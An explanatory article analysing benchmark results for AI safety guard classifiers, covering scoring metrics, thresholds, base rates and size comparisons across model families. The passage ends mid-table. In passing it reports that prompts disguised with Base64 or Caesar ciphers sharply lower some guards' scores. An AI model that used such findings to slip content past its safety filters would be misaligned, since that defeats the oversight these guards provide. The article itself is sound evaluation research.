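# Why larger safety guard models sometimes score worse than smaller ones

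## What is a guard model, and how is it scored?

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding system can block or allow the text. Most guards are language models that developers have trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text. A guard's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, so a 0.6B model has 600 million parameters and a 120B model has 120 billion.

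A guard model reads every message, so a larger, slower one delays every answer. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Meta's first guard of this kind on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models available to them, mainly because a small model is cheaper and easier to run. On many benchmarks (fixed sets of labelled test items), a smaller guard also scores higher than a larger one, sometimes a larger model from the same developer, even though anyone paying for a larger guard expects better verdicts. To explain these results, we first need to know what a guard outputs and what testers count.

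### Before and after the answer

A chatbot's operator can run a guard at two points. Before the chatbot answers, the guard reads the user's prompt, and if it classifies the prompt as unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal. After the chatbot answers, the guard reads the reply, with the prompt as context, and the operator can withhold the reply if the guard classifies it as unsafe.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested several guards with Tulu 2, an open 7B chatbot, on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards). Without a guard, the chatbot complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. With their own guard, WildGuard, checking both prompt and reply, it complied with 2.4%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the stricter version of a guard from Nvidia,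 reduced compliance to 12.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 16.0%. A guard can fail by missing harmful content or by blocking harmless content, and every metric below is a way of weighing these two failures.

Judging prompts and judging replies are different tasks because, as Inan and colleagues point out, users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it encourages a crime. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the prompt is unsafe and the reply is safe. Papers therefore report prompt scores and reply scores separately, and a guard can do well on one and badly on the other. Some guards, including WildGuard, also detect whether a reply is a refusal. Harm labels can't be used for this, because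 if someone asks how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a needless refusal are equally harmless.

### One classification, step by step

Take the tiger reply and follow it through Llama Guard. The system first pastes it into a template, the fixed text around the item. Llama Guard's template has four parts:

1. an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
2. the safety policy, meaning the rules and harm categories that decide what counts as unsafe (the list of categories alone is the taxonomy);
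3. the conversation;
4. the required form of the answer.

The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the tiger reply, it produces "unsafe" and, on a new line, "O3", the code for criminal planning. Finally, a parser, which is a short program, reads the first line and records the item as unsafe. To classify the user's question instead, the system uses the same model with a reworded instruction.

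Other guards differ at every step. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google's series of guard models of the same name. According to Google's model card, the series' template casts the model as a policy expert, then presents the text and a safety guideline, and ends with the question of whether the text violates that guideline. The model must begin its answer with "Yes", meaning unsafe, or "No". For an overall verdict, Zeng and colleagues take the highest probability of a violation across all harm types.

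Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Most benchmarks have only two labels, so a tester must decide whether to count the middle one as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results both ways. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The model and its output are the same in both modes, and only the parser's rule changes.

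The guards also differ in how much of the policy they receive when they classify content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers never receive the policy and have to infer it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy together with the content, generates a chain of reasoning, and then gives its verdict.

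This scoring works only if the parser can find a verdict in the model's output. When Inan and colleagues tested the untuned Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, it produced only malformed answers, and they set its score to zero. That zero reflects the model's failure to follow the answer format, so it isn't evidence of whether the model could tell toxic prompts from harmless ones.

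### The verdict as a number

Before a language model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester can read those probabilities directly and get a graded score in place of a bare verdict. For a guard that answers "Yes" or "No":

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. The guard flags an item when its score reaches a chosen threshold. This item passes as safe at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 gets it flagged without any change to the model.

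Zeng and colleagues add two optional smoothing terms to this formula but switch them off in their main tests. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the paper on IBM's series, refines the formula by adding up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the twenty most probable tokens. A tester who just takes the generated word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5, because with two possible answers the model generates the more probable one.

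The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, though. YuFeng-XGuard, a guard from another Alibaba group, outputs a risk category as its first token, and its developers compare that token's probability with an adjustable threshold. In the tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), they set the threshold to 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Imagine a benchmark with 100 unsafe and 100 safe items, and a guard that does this:

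| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe items | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 80/100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 10/100 = 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 80/90 = 0.89. Accuracy is the share of all items that it gets right: 170/200 = 0.85. F1, the number that guard papers quote most, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

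F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

The base rate, written p, is the share of items in the test set that are labelled unsafe, here 0.50. Changing it can change a guard's scores even when the guard's error rates stay the same. If the same guard is tested on 100 unsafe and 900 safe items, it flags 90 safe items, so precision drops to 0.47 and F1 to 0.59, while accuracy rises to 0.89.

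"Accuracy" sometimes refers to a stricter measure. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an item in its internal test as correct only if the guard's labels match the correct labels under every policy supplied with it. The 120B model's 46.3% on that test therefore does not mean it did worse than a coin toss.

F1 and accuracy measure a guard at one threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall at each step, and measures the area under the curve. A perfect guard gets 1, and random scores get roughly the base rate, so AUPRC also shifts with the mix of items. Padhi and colleagues report a related figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots recall against the false-positive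 rate. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. Random scores get an AUC of 0.5, whatever the base rate.

Both areas need probabilities, which some systems do not provide, so some tables score guards differently. Zeng and colleagues report "optimal F1", the best F1 that any threshold achieves, for guards with probabilities, and ordinary F1 for guards without them, such as WildGuard. This gives ShieldGemma, which provides probabilities, an advantage in that table. The Qwen3Guard averages have a similar advantage because the Qwen team uses the better of strict and loose mode for each benchmark.

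### Separating ability from strictness

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a guard separates unsafe from safe items wherever its threshold lies. It comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For the guard above, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12. A guard that flags safe and unsafe items at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

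Now raise the threshold until the guard flags only 2 of the 100 safe items. If its scores follow normal curves of equal width for both kinds of item, it catches about 53 of the unsafe ones. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.68 and d′ stays at 2.12. The normal-curve assumption is only an approximation for real guards, and d′ breaks down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. It is still the simplest way to ask whether two guards differ in ability or only in strictness. Few guard papers print the false-positive rate, but it follows from recall, precision and the base rate:

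false-positive rate = recall × p × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p))

A strict guard flags more than a permissive one. The word "conservative" is best avoided because it has two opposite meanings in the literature. The Qwen team writes that WildGuard behaves "overly conservatively" on one benchmark, meaning that it flags too much. In signal detection theory, a conservative observer rarely reports a signal, so a conservative guard would flag too little.

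### The guard that flags everything

A useful baseline needs no model at all. Let a guard flag every item. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the base rate p, because a share p of what it flags really is unsafe. Accuracy is also p, since it gets the unsafe items right and all the others wrong. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p)

On a balanced set, a program that labels every item "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.667. A guard that scores 0.65 on such a set does worse than that program, though its score can look like that of a mediocre but working guard. The baselines below are calculated from the item counts that Padhi and colleagues publish for their test sets.

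| Test set | Unsafe / all items | Base rate | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 100 / 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AegisSafetyTest (prompts) | 233 / 359 | 0.649 | 0.787 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 1,733 / 3,021 | 0.574 | 0.729 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 522 / 1,680 | 0.311 | 0.474 |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 362 / 2,853 | 0.127 | 0.225 |

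Padhi and colleagues tested four Llama Guard models on AegisSafetyTest, and all four fell below the 0.787 line, with F1 scores from 0.681 to 0.743. Their AUCs ran from 0.780 to 0.852, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. So the models' scores separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, and F1 is low because the models seldom flag prompts.

SimpleSafetyTests contains no safe items, so precision is always 1, F1 depends on recall alone, and a guard model isn't penalized for being too strict. The same is true of the HarmBench prompt set, which has 239 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Rao and colleagues average F1 over five prompt benchmarks, including these two.

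Papers can disagree even about the share of harmful items in a test set. For a set of replies to prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, Rao and colleagues report 368 harmful and 78 harmless replies, and Padhi and colleagues report the reverse. A guard model that flagged every reply would have an F1 score of 0.904 by the first count and 0.298 by the second.

### The main families

| Family (developer) | Year | Sizes | Base model |
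|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 2023 | 7B | Llama 2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 8B | Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1B, 8B | Llama 3.2 (1B), Llama 3.1 (8B) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12B | Llama 4 Scout, cut down |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (IBM) | 2024 | 2B, 8B | Granite 3.0 |
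| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Qwen3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | 20B, 120B | gpt-oss |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | 2026 | 0.6B, 8B | Qwen3 |

The cleanest evidence about size comes from a size series, which is a set of guards of different sizes from one developer and one generation, such as the three Qwen3Guard models. Llama Guard as a whole is not a size series. The *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* describes the 12B model as a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout that also handles images, so it differs from the 8B Llama Guard 3 in base model and task as well as size.

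## Do larger guard models really score worse?

Larger guard models usually don't score worse. Within a size series, the larger guard wins far more tests than it loses. Most of its losses are by two points or less (a point is 0.01 of F1 or AUPRC), though a few are much bigger.

The idea that larger guard models score worse comes partly from tables that compare guards from different developers. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard with 0.3B parameters, concludes from such a comparison that a bigger model is not necessarily a better classifier. Its main example is ShieldGemma 27B, the largest guard in the set, which has an average F1 of 69.6, against 88.0 for WildGuard 7B. But Google built ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard, using different base models, training data and safety policies, so the comparison can't show that size caused the 18-point gap. Comparing ShieldGemma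 27B with ShieldGemma 9B is a much better test of the effect of size.

### ShieldGemma: the 27B model slips, on one metric

Google's team fine-tuned all three ShieldGemma models on the same 10,500 examples, with the same batch size and learning rate, so the models differ mainly in size. Each cell in the table gives the AUPRC and then the optimal F1 reported in *ShieldGemma*.

| Test | 2B | 9B | 27B |
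|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own prompts | 0.887 / 0.825 | 0.894 / 0.828 | 0.883 / 0.830 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 / 0.812 | 0.907 / 0.821 | 0.886 / 0.805 |
| ToxicChat | 0.778 / 0.704 | 0.782 / 0.694 | 0.811 / 0.729 |
| Google's own replies | 0.802 / 0.743 | 0.817 / 0.753 | 0.806 / 0.758 |

The 27B model's AUPRC is lower than the 9B model's on three of the four tests, by 1.1, 2.1 and 1.1 points, and slightly lower than the 2B model's on two of those three. On the fourth test, ToxicChat, it is 2.9 points higher than the 9B model's.

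In optimal F1, however, the 27B model beats the 9B model on three of the four tests and loses only on OpenAI Moderation. Averages calculated from the published table put the 9B model ahead by only about a third of a point in AUPRC, and the 27B model ahead by about two thirds of a point in optimal F1. Google's team calls the three models comparable on its own two test sets and says the 9B and 27B models generalize slightly better on the two outside ones.

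The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also compares the 9B and 27B models, as baselines for the Qwen team's own guards. The 27B model scores higher on five of six averages, including English replies (65.9 against 62.2) and multilingual prompts (61.4 against 55.4). It scores lower only on English prompts (70.0 against 70.4). The Qwen team probably copied the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation scores from Google, since they match Google's optimal F1 to the last digit, so this check is only partly independent. The other results also show the 27B model doing somewhat better overall, with exceptions.

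The measured gap between the two smaller models depends heavily on who tests them. In Google's tests, the optimal F1 scores of the 2B and 9B models are never more than a point apart. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran both models with the original code on six prompt benchmarks and got average F1 scores of 9.4 for the 2B model and 68.8 for the 9B. Optimal F1 is calculated at each model's best possible threshold, and the threshold of a guard in use may be far from that.

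### Qwen3Guard: a clear step, then a plateau

With Qwen3Guard, the first increase in size pays off much more reliably than the second. These are F1 scores:

| Task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 tests) | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English replies (7 tests) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts (3 tests) | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese replies (4 tests) | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
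| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual replies (PolyGuard) | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 93.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.0 |

The 4B model beats the 0.6B model in every row. The 8B model beats the 4B in four rows and loses in four. Its worst loss is on detecting refusals in XSTest, where it scores two points below the 4B and also trails the 0.6B. Recall barely changes (98.9 for the 4B, 98.3 for the 8B), but precision falls from 90.7 to 87.5, so the 8B model more often misclassifies an ordinary answer as a refusal. Size helps most on multilingual prompts, where the 8B model leads the 0.6B by ten points.

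All the harm averages in this table take the better of strict and loose mode on each benchmark, a choice nobody running the guard can make in advance. The 8B model's small lead over the 4B model on English replies comes entirely from this choice and disappears in strict mode. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists both models with an average of 83.57 on six English reply tests, and the Qwen team's strict-mode scores on those tests give the same average for both (calculated from the published table). On the seventh test, which uses reasoning text, both models score 84.0 in strict mode.

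The 8B model's lead on English prompts is also uncertain. The main results table gives the 4B model 85.6 on WildGuardTest in strict mode, but a later table in the same report lists 88.4 for what should be the same score. Another Alibaba group reran the test in *YuFeng-XGuard* and got 87.8, which suggests that the higher figure is closer to correct. Using 88.4 raises the 4B model's average to 89.7 and reduces the 8B model's lead from 0.7 points to 0.3.

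That group also tested Qwen3Guard on ten prompt benchmarks with the mode held fixed. The averages for the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models were 75.6, 77.4 and 77.7 in strict mode, and 76.2, 78.2 and 78.1 in loose mode. In both modes, the 4B model scores about two points higher than the 0.6B model, and the 8B model scores within 0.3 points of the 4B model.

### GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues trained 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models on about 127,500 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Average F1 over prompts, replies and refusals rises with model size, from 81.75 for the 1B model to 82.50 for the 3B and 84.09 for the 8B.

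Scores on individual tests follow model size less closely. On refusals in XSTest, the 3B model scores 80.3, while the 1B scores 91.3 and the 8B scores 93.7. This dip looks specific to the 3B model, since the 8B should score even lower if size itself hurt refusal detection. On the HarmBench prompts, the 1B model missed 17 of 239, while the 3B missed 47 and the 8B missed 36 (calculated from the published scores). These prompts are all harmful, so the 1B model may have done better simply because it is stricter.

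Liu and colleagues also varied the training data. The scores below are average F1 on prompts after the first stage of training. The sample counts show that each smaller set is exactly the full set minus one source, although the paper presents the rows as growing amounts of data.

| Training examples | Source left out | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,358 | BeaverTails | 76.09 | 77.70 | 77.83 |
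| 116,746 | Aegis | 78.51 | 79.16 | 80.21 |
| 124,743 | ToxicChat | 78.22 | 79.48 | 80.13 |
| 127,544 | none | 78.57 | 80.00 | 80.35 |

Larger models score higher in every row, but the 1B model trained on the full data beats the 8B model trained without BeaverTails, 78.57 to 77.83. Adding BeaverTails raised the 1B model's score by 2.5 points, more than the 1.8-point gap between the 1B and 8B models when both are trained on the full data.

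YuFeng-XGuard is a less independent comparison, because its developers used distillation, training the 0.6B model to imitate the output probabilities of the 8B model. The 8B model scores slightly higher, by 82.8 to 82.5 on prompts and 85.7 to 84.8 on replies. The gap is wider in the multilingual tests, at about three points for both prompts and replies.

Neither model scores higher on every test behind these averages. The 0.6B model scores 3.3 points higher on ToxicChat and 4.4 points higher on a set of reasoning text, while the 8B model scores 9.1 points higher on XSTest replies. A reader who saw only the first two results could easily conclude that the smaller model was better.

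### Other series, including those of 2026

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard compares the largest pair, a 120B and a 20B model. The 120B model scores higher on the internal multi-policy test, 46.3% to 43.6%. The two tie at 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation, and the 20B model scores higher on ToxicChat, 79.9 to 79.3. Among the ordinary gpt-oss models, which have not had guard training, the 120B model leads on all three tests, but by only 0.4 points on the internal one. Guard training therefore widened the 120B model's lead on the multi-policy test and eliminated it on the two public benchmarks.

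In the guard series released in 2026, larger models mostly score better, but by small margins. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, introduces 0.8B and 4B guards that classify only prompts. Over seven benchmarks, the 4B model has an average F1 of 92.0, compared with 90.9 for the 0.8B model, and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 4.3%. *PGuard* (2026) applies one training recipe to Qwen models from 8B to 122B and finds that the benefit of a larger model varies by task.

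Two guards can score about a point apart in F1 and still differ in ways users would notice. *Exstill* (2026), a paper mainly about a chip for running language models, also covers two Polyglot-DC guards, with 1.7B and 4B parameters. The 4B guard scores only about one point higher on each aggregate F1 measure, but it wrongly flags 9.8% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, compared with 20.0% for the 1.7B guard.

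Most of these figures come from developers testing their own guards. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check. It tested 18 guards on prompts, on the reasoning that chatbots wrote before answering, and on the final replies, with labels set by a majority vote of three large language models. The test included five series of guards that come in different sizes, and in all five the largest guard had the highest overall score on all three kinds of text. The margins vary widely. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, improves from 65.9 to 82.6 on reasoning text between its 0.5B and 8B versions, while YuFeng-XGuard improves only from 88.24 to 88.27 on prompts.

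### The large reversals

Larger models sometimes score worse by too much for noise to explain. The clearest example within a single series comes from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same three Llama models on labels without the reasoning steps. Average F1 over the three tasks fell with size, from 74.7 for the 1B model to 72.7 for the 3B and 67.5 for the 8B. When they trained the models on nearly the same examples with reasoning added, the average rose with size, from 81.0 to 81.9 and 83.3.

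In the labels-only experiment, the models' ranking changed from task to task. The 8B model was the worst of the three on prompts and refusals but the best on replies, while the 3B was the best on prompts and the worst on replies. That looks more like erratic training than a steady effect of size, but the published table gives one figure per model, with no repeated runs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

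Qwen3Guard shows another large reversal in loose mode. On the prompts of SEval2.0, which the YuFeng-XGuard team used to check whether guards let constructive content through, F1 falls from 48.2 for the 0.6B model to 38.9 for the 4B and 38.0 for the 8B. In strict mode, the same models score 72.8, 80.8 and 79.9. The pattern is similar on BreakShell, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the 0.6B model leads the 8B by almost ten points in loose mode, but all three score within a point of one another in strict mode. The larger models evidently detect many of these prompts but label them "controversial", which loose mode counts as safe.

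Encrypted text causes the largest reversals. Wu and colleagues separately scored items in which the attacker had disguised the prompt with a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher. On the replies to these prompts, PolyGuard 0.5B scores 42.3 and the 8B model scores 29.9. On the reasoning text, they score 38.2 and 15.3, and Llama Guard 3 1B also outscores the 8B version.

These wins may not require any understanding of the text. ShieldGemma 2B and 9B get identical scores, to two decimal places, at all three stages, as they would if both flagged everything. If they did, a model that flags everything scores 40.1 on these replies and 55.5 on the reasoning text. PolyGuard 0.5B scores about two points higher than that on the replies and well below it on the reasoning text.

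Other cases where a smaller guard outscores a larger one from the same family are also related to how readily each guard flags. For example, Granite Guardian 3B beats the 5B model on requests in one domain of *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X.

### The tally

The table below counts individual tests for each pair of models. ShieldGemma's row uses AUPRC, and the others use F1, except for OpenAI's internal test, which uses accuracy. Qwen3Guard's count uses its better-scoring mode on each harm test and includes the two refusal tests. PolyGuard's three "tests" are the three stages in the study by Wu and colleagues. All counts and average gaps are calculated from the published tables, with every test weighted equally. The last two pairs use only published averages.

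| Pair | Ahead on average, in points | Tests won by larger / level / won by smaller | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B, 9B | 9B by 1.2 | 4 / 0 / 0 | none |
| ShieldGemma 9B, 27B | 9B by 0.4 | 1 / 0 / 3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 4B | 4B by 2.2 | 23 / 1 / 1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, 8B | 8B by 0.3 | 12 / 5 / 8 | 2.0 |
| GuardReasoner 1B, 3B | 3B by 0.2 | 10 / 0 / 3 | 11.0 |
| GuardReasoner 3B, 8B | 8B by 1.5 | 9 / 0 / 4 | 1.5 |
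| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B, 8B | 8B by 1.1 | 19 / 0 / 8 | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, 120B | 120B by 0.7 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.6 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B, 8B | 8B by 13.3 | 3 / 0 / 0 | none |
| HaloGuard 1.0 0.8B, 4B | 4B by 1.1 | average of 7 tests | – |
| Polyglot-DC 1.7B, 4B | 4B by about 1 | averages only | – |

In the nine rows with single tests, the larger guard wins 82 of 117 comparisons, ties 7 and loses 28. The gap exceeds two points in 39 comparisons, and the larger guard wins 33 of those. One of the six it loses depends on the doubtful WildGuardTest score for Qwen3Guard 4B.

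The two-point cutoff is rough, but it is about where sampling error starts to matter. A guard that gets 90% of 500 items right has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, the difference between 99.5 and 100.0 is a single missed prompt. Two guards tested on the same items tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between them is somewhat more reliable than either score alone. But the developers' tables for ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard have no error bars, so readers can't tell which of the 22 smaller losses would recur on a second test set.

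## How much of the gap comes from the threshold?

In several published reversals, the threshold explains most or all of the gap. If most items in a test are harmful, a guard that flags freely can outscore one that is better at telling harmful from harmless. The published tables often contain enough numbers to check for this.

### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts and ranked them by accuracy. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks that other researchers had collected, and most of the harmless ones were ordinary conversations. In two series, the smaller guard scored higher. Llama Guard 3 1B got 59.9% of the prompts right and the 8B got 48.4%, while ShieldGemma 2B got 62.4% and the 9B got 54.7%. Young calls this inverse scaling and suggests that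 larger models may memorize patterns from benchmarks, while smaller ones generalize better.

Young also gives each guard's accuracy on harmful prompts, which is its recall, and on harmless prompts, which is 100% minus its false-positive rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the published table.

| Guard | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
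| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3 | 82.0 | 8.8 | 2.27 |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8 | 78.0 | 8.2 | 2.16 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 1.92 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4 | 44.9 | 5.7 | 1.45 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7 | 44.8 | 10.2 | 1.14 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 57.6 | 35.9 | 0.55 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5 | 49.9 | 34.3 | 0.40 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7 | 32.2 | 4.1 | 1.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 1.15 |
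| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | 38.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.82 |

Llama Guard 3 1B ranks sixth by accuracy and the 8B model ranks ninth, but ranking by d′ swaps their positions. The 1B model catches more harmful prompts because it flags more prompts of both kinds, including over a third of the harmless ones. The 8B model rarely flags a prompt, but is usually right when it does.

If an operator could lower the 8B model's threshold until it flagged 35.9% of harmless prompts, as the 1B does, the 8B would catch about 78% of the harmful prompts, compared with 57.6% for the 1B, and its accuracy on Young's test would be about 73%. These estimates assume that the 8B's scores follow the normal curves used to calculate d′. If they do, the threshold accounts for more than the whole 11.5-point gap.

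The mix of prompts accounts for the rest. Young's test has 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so a program that flagged every prompt would score 64.7%. That is higher than the scores of seven of the ten guards, including all four in the two reversals. Young's chart marks 50% as chance level, which is right for a coin toss but too low a baseline for a test where "harmful" is the correct answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

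Accuracy is recall times the share of harmful prompts, plus the pass rate on harmless prompts times the share of harmless ones. For the two Llama Guard models, the totals are equal when

57.6p + 64.1(1 − p) = 21.8p + 97.3(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.48. If fewer than about 48% of the prompts are harmful, the 8B model has the higher accuracy. At 10%, it would score about 90% and the 1B about 63%. That isn't much of an achievement either, since a guard that flagged nothing would also score 90%.

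Error counts are more useful to an operator. Among 1,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful, the 1B model would catch about 29 harmful prompts and wrongly block about 341 harmless ones. The 8B model would catch 11 and wrongly block 26. Neither is a good filter, but few operators could accept blocking as many harmless prompts as the 1B model does.

The sources listed in Young's paper add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. The published accuracies fit 510 harmless prompts, but the list contains 610, so the extra 100 are harmless. Including them would lower the share of harmful prompts to 60.5%, which is still high enough for the 1B model to score higher.

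The more serious problem is that some guards gave answers Young's parser couldn't read as a verdict, and the accuracy table seems to count these as errors. In that table, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B catches 49.9% of harmful prompts, but its miss rate in the text is only 12.5%, which leaves more than a third without a clear verdict. For harmless prompts, the accuracy table implies a false-positive rate of 34.3%, while the text gives 25.7%. So the rates in the table above are upper limits, and a guard with many unreadable answers may have a higher d′ than the one shown there.

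With its recall unchanged, Llama Guard 3 1B would match the 8B's d′ only if its real false-positive rate were about 17%. That would require more than half of its apparent false alarms to be unreadable answers. The paper doesn't give enough detail to rule that out.

### ShieldGemma: a smaller gap, but still a gap

The threshold explains less of the ShieldGemma reversal. The 2B model flags more prompts than the 9B, but it also has a higher d′, 1.45 against 1.28. If the 2B flagged only 4.1% of harmless prompts, as the 9B does, it would catch about 39% of harmful ones, compared with the 9B's 32%. Its lead in accuracy would shrink from 7.7 to about 4.2 points, so a little under half of the gap comes from the threshold.

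The remainder could be noise. The false-positive rates are based on about 29 wrongly flagged prompts for the 2B model and 21 for the 9B. The difference in d′ is about 0.17, with a standard error of roughly 0.15 if the two results are treated as independent. For the Llama Guard pair, the difference is 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.14, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

### GuardSet-X: a small guard at chance level

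The second case is *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark with a better design for measuring over-flagging. Its creators used a language model to extract over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 real policies, such as platform rules, company codes of conduct and the EU AI Act. Models with weak or no safety training then wrote items that broke each rule. The safe counterparts came from another prompt, for the smallest edit that would make an item's purpose clearly harmless while keeping the sensitive topic.

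This process produced over 100,000 items in eight domains, balanced between safe and unsafe. The safe items keep most of the wording of the unsafe ones, so a guard can't do well just by spotting alarming words.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and concluded that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. Llama Guard 3 1B had an average F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8B version. Granite Guardian 3B had an average F1 of 0.774, compared with 0.749 for the 5B version.

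The comparison leaves out a third pair, ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, because both models did poorly. The 9B model had the higher F1 in all 12 columns of the main results table. Leaving the pair out makes the case against larger models look stronger than it does in the full table.

The main table gives F1 and recall but not precision. Precision can be recovered by rearranging the formula for F1. Writing F for F1, R for recall and P for precision:

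F = 2PR/(P + R), so P = FR/(2R − F)

For Llama Guard 3 1B in finance, F is 0.469 and R is 0.446, so P = 0.209/0.423 = 0.49. On a balanced test, a guard that flags at random has a precision of 0.50, because half of what it flags is unsafe. The precision columns below are calculated from the published table, and all figures are percentages.

| Area | 1B: F1 / recall | 1B: precision | 8B: F1 / recall | 8B: precision |
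|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 46.7 / 44.1 | 50 | 61.2 / 49.4 | 80 |
| Social media, community | 47.2 / 45.0 | 50 | 63.3 / 52.2 | 80 |
| Social media, streaming | 46.5 / 44.1 | 49 | 63.5 / 51.6 | 83 |
| EU AI Act | 50.4 / 51.9 | 49 | 37.0 / 38.7 | 35 |
| GDPR | 50.9 / 52.9 | 49 | 32.7 / 24.5 | 49 |
| Human resources, service firms | 48.2 / 46.4 | 50 | 27.4 / 17.7 | 61 |
| Human resources, customer-facing firms | 47.2 / 45.2 | 49 | 26.8 / 16.9 | 65 |
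| Finance | 46.9 / 44.6 | 49 | 49.6 / 49.0 | 50 |
| Law | 48.1 / 46.8 | 49 | 44.2 / 49.2 | 40 |
| Education | 46.0 / 43.9 | 48 | 28.6 / 19.0 | 58 |
| Code | 50.0 / 52.0 | 48 | 13.8 / 7.5 | 86 |
| Cybersecurity | 51.8 / 53.3 | 50 | 81.6 / 69.8 | 98 |

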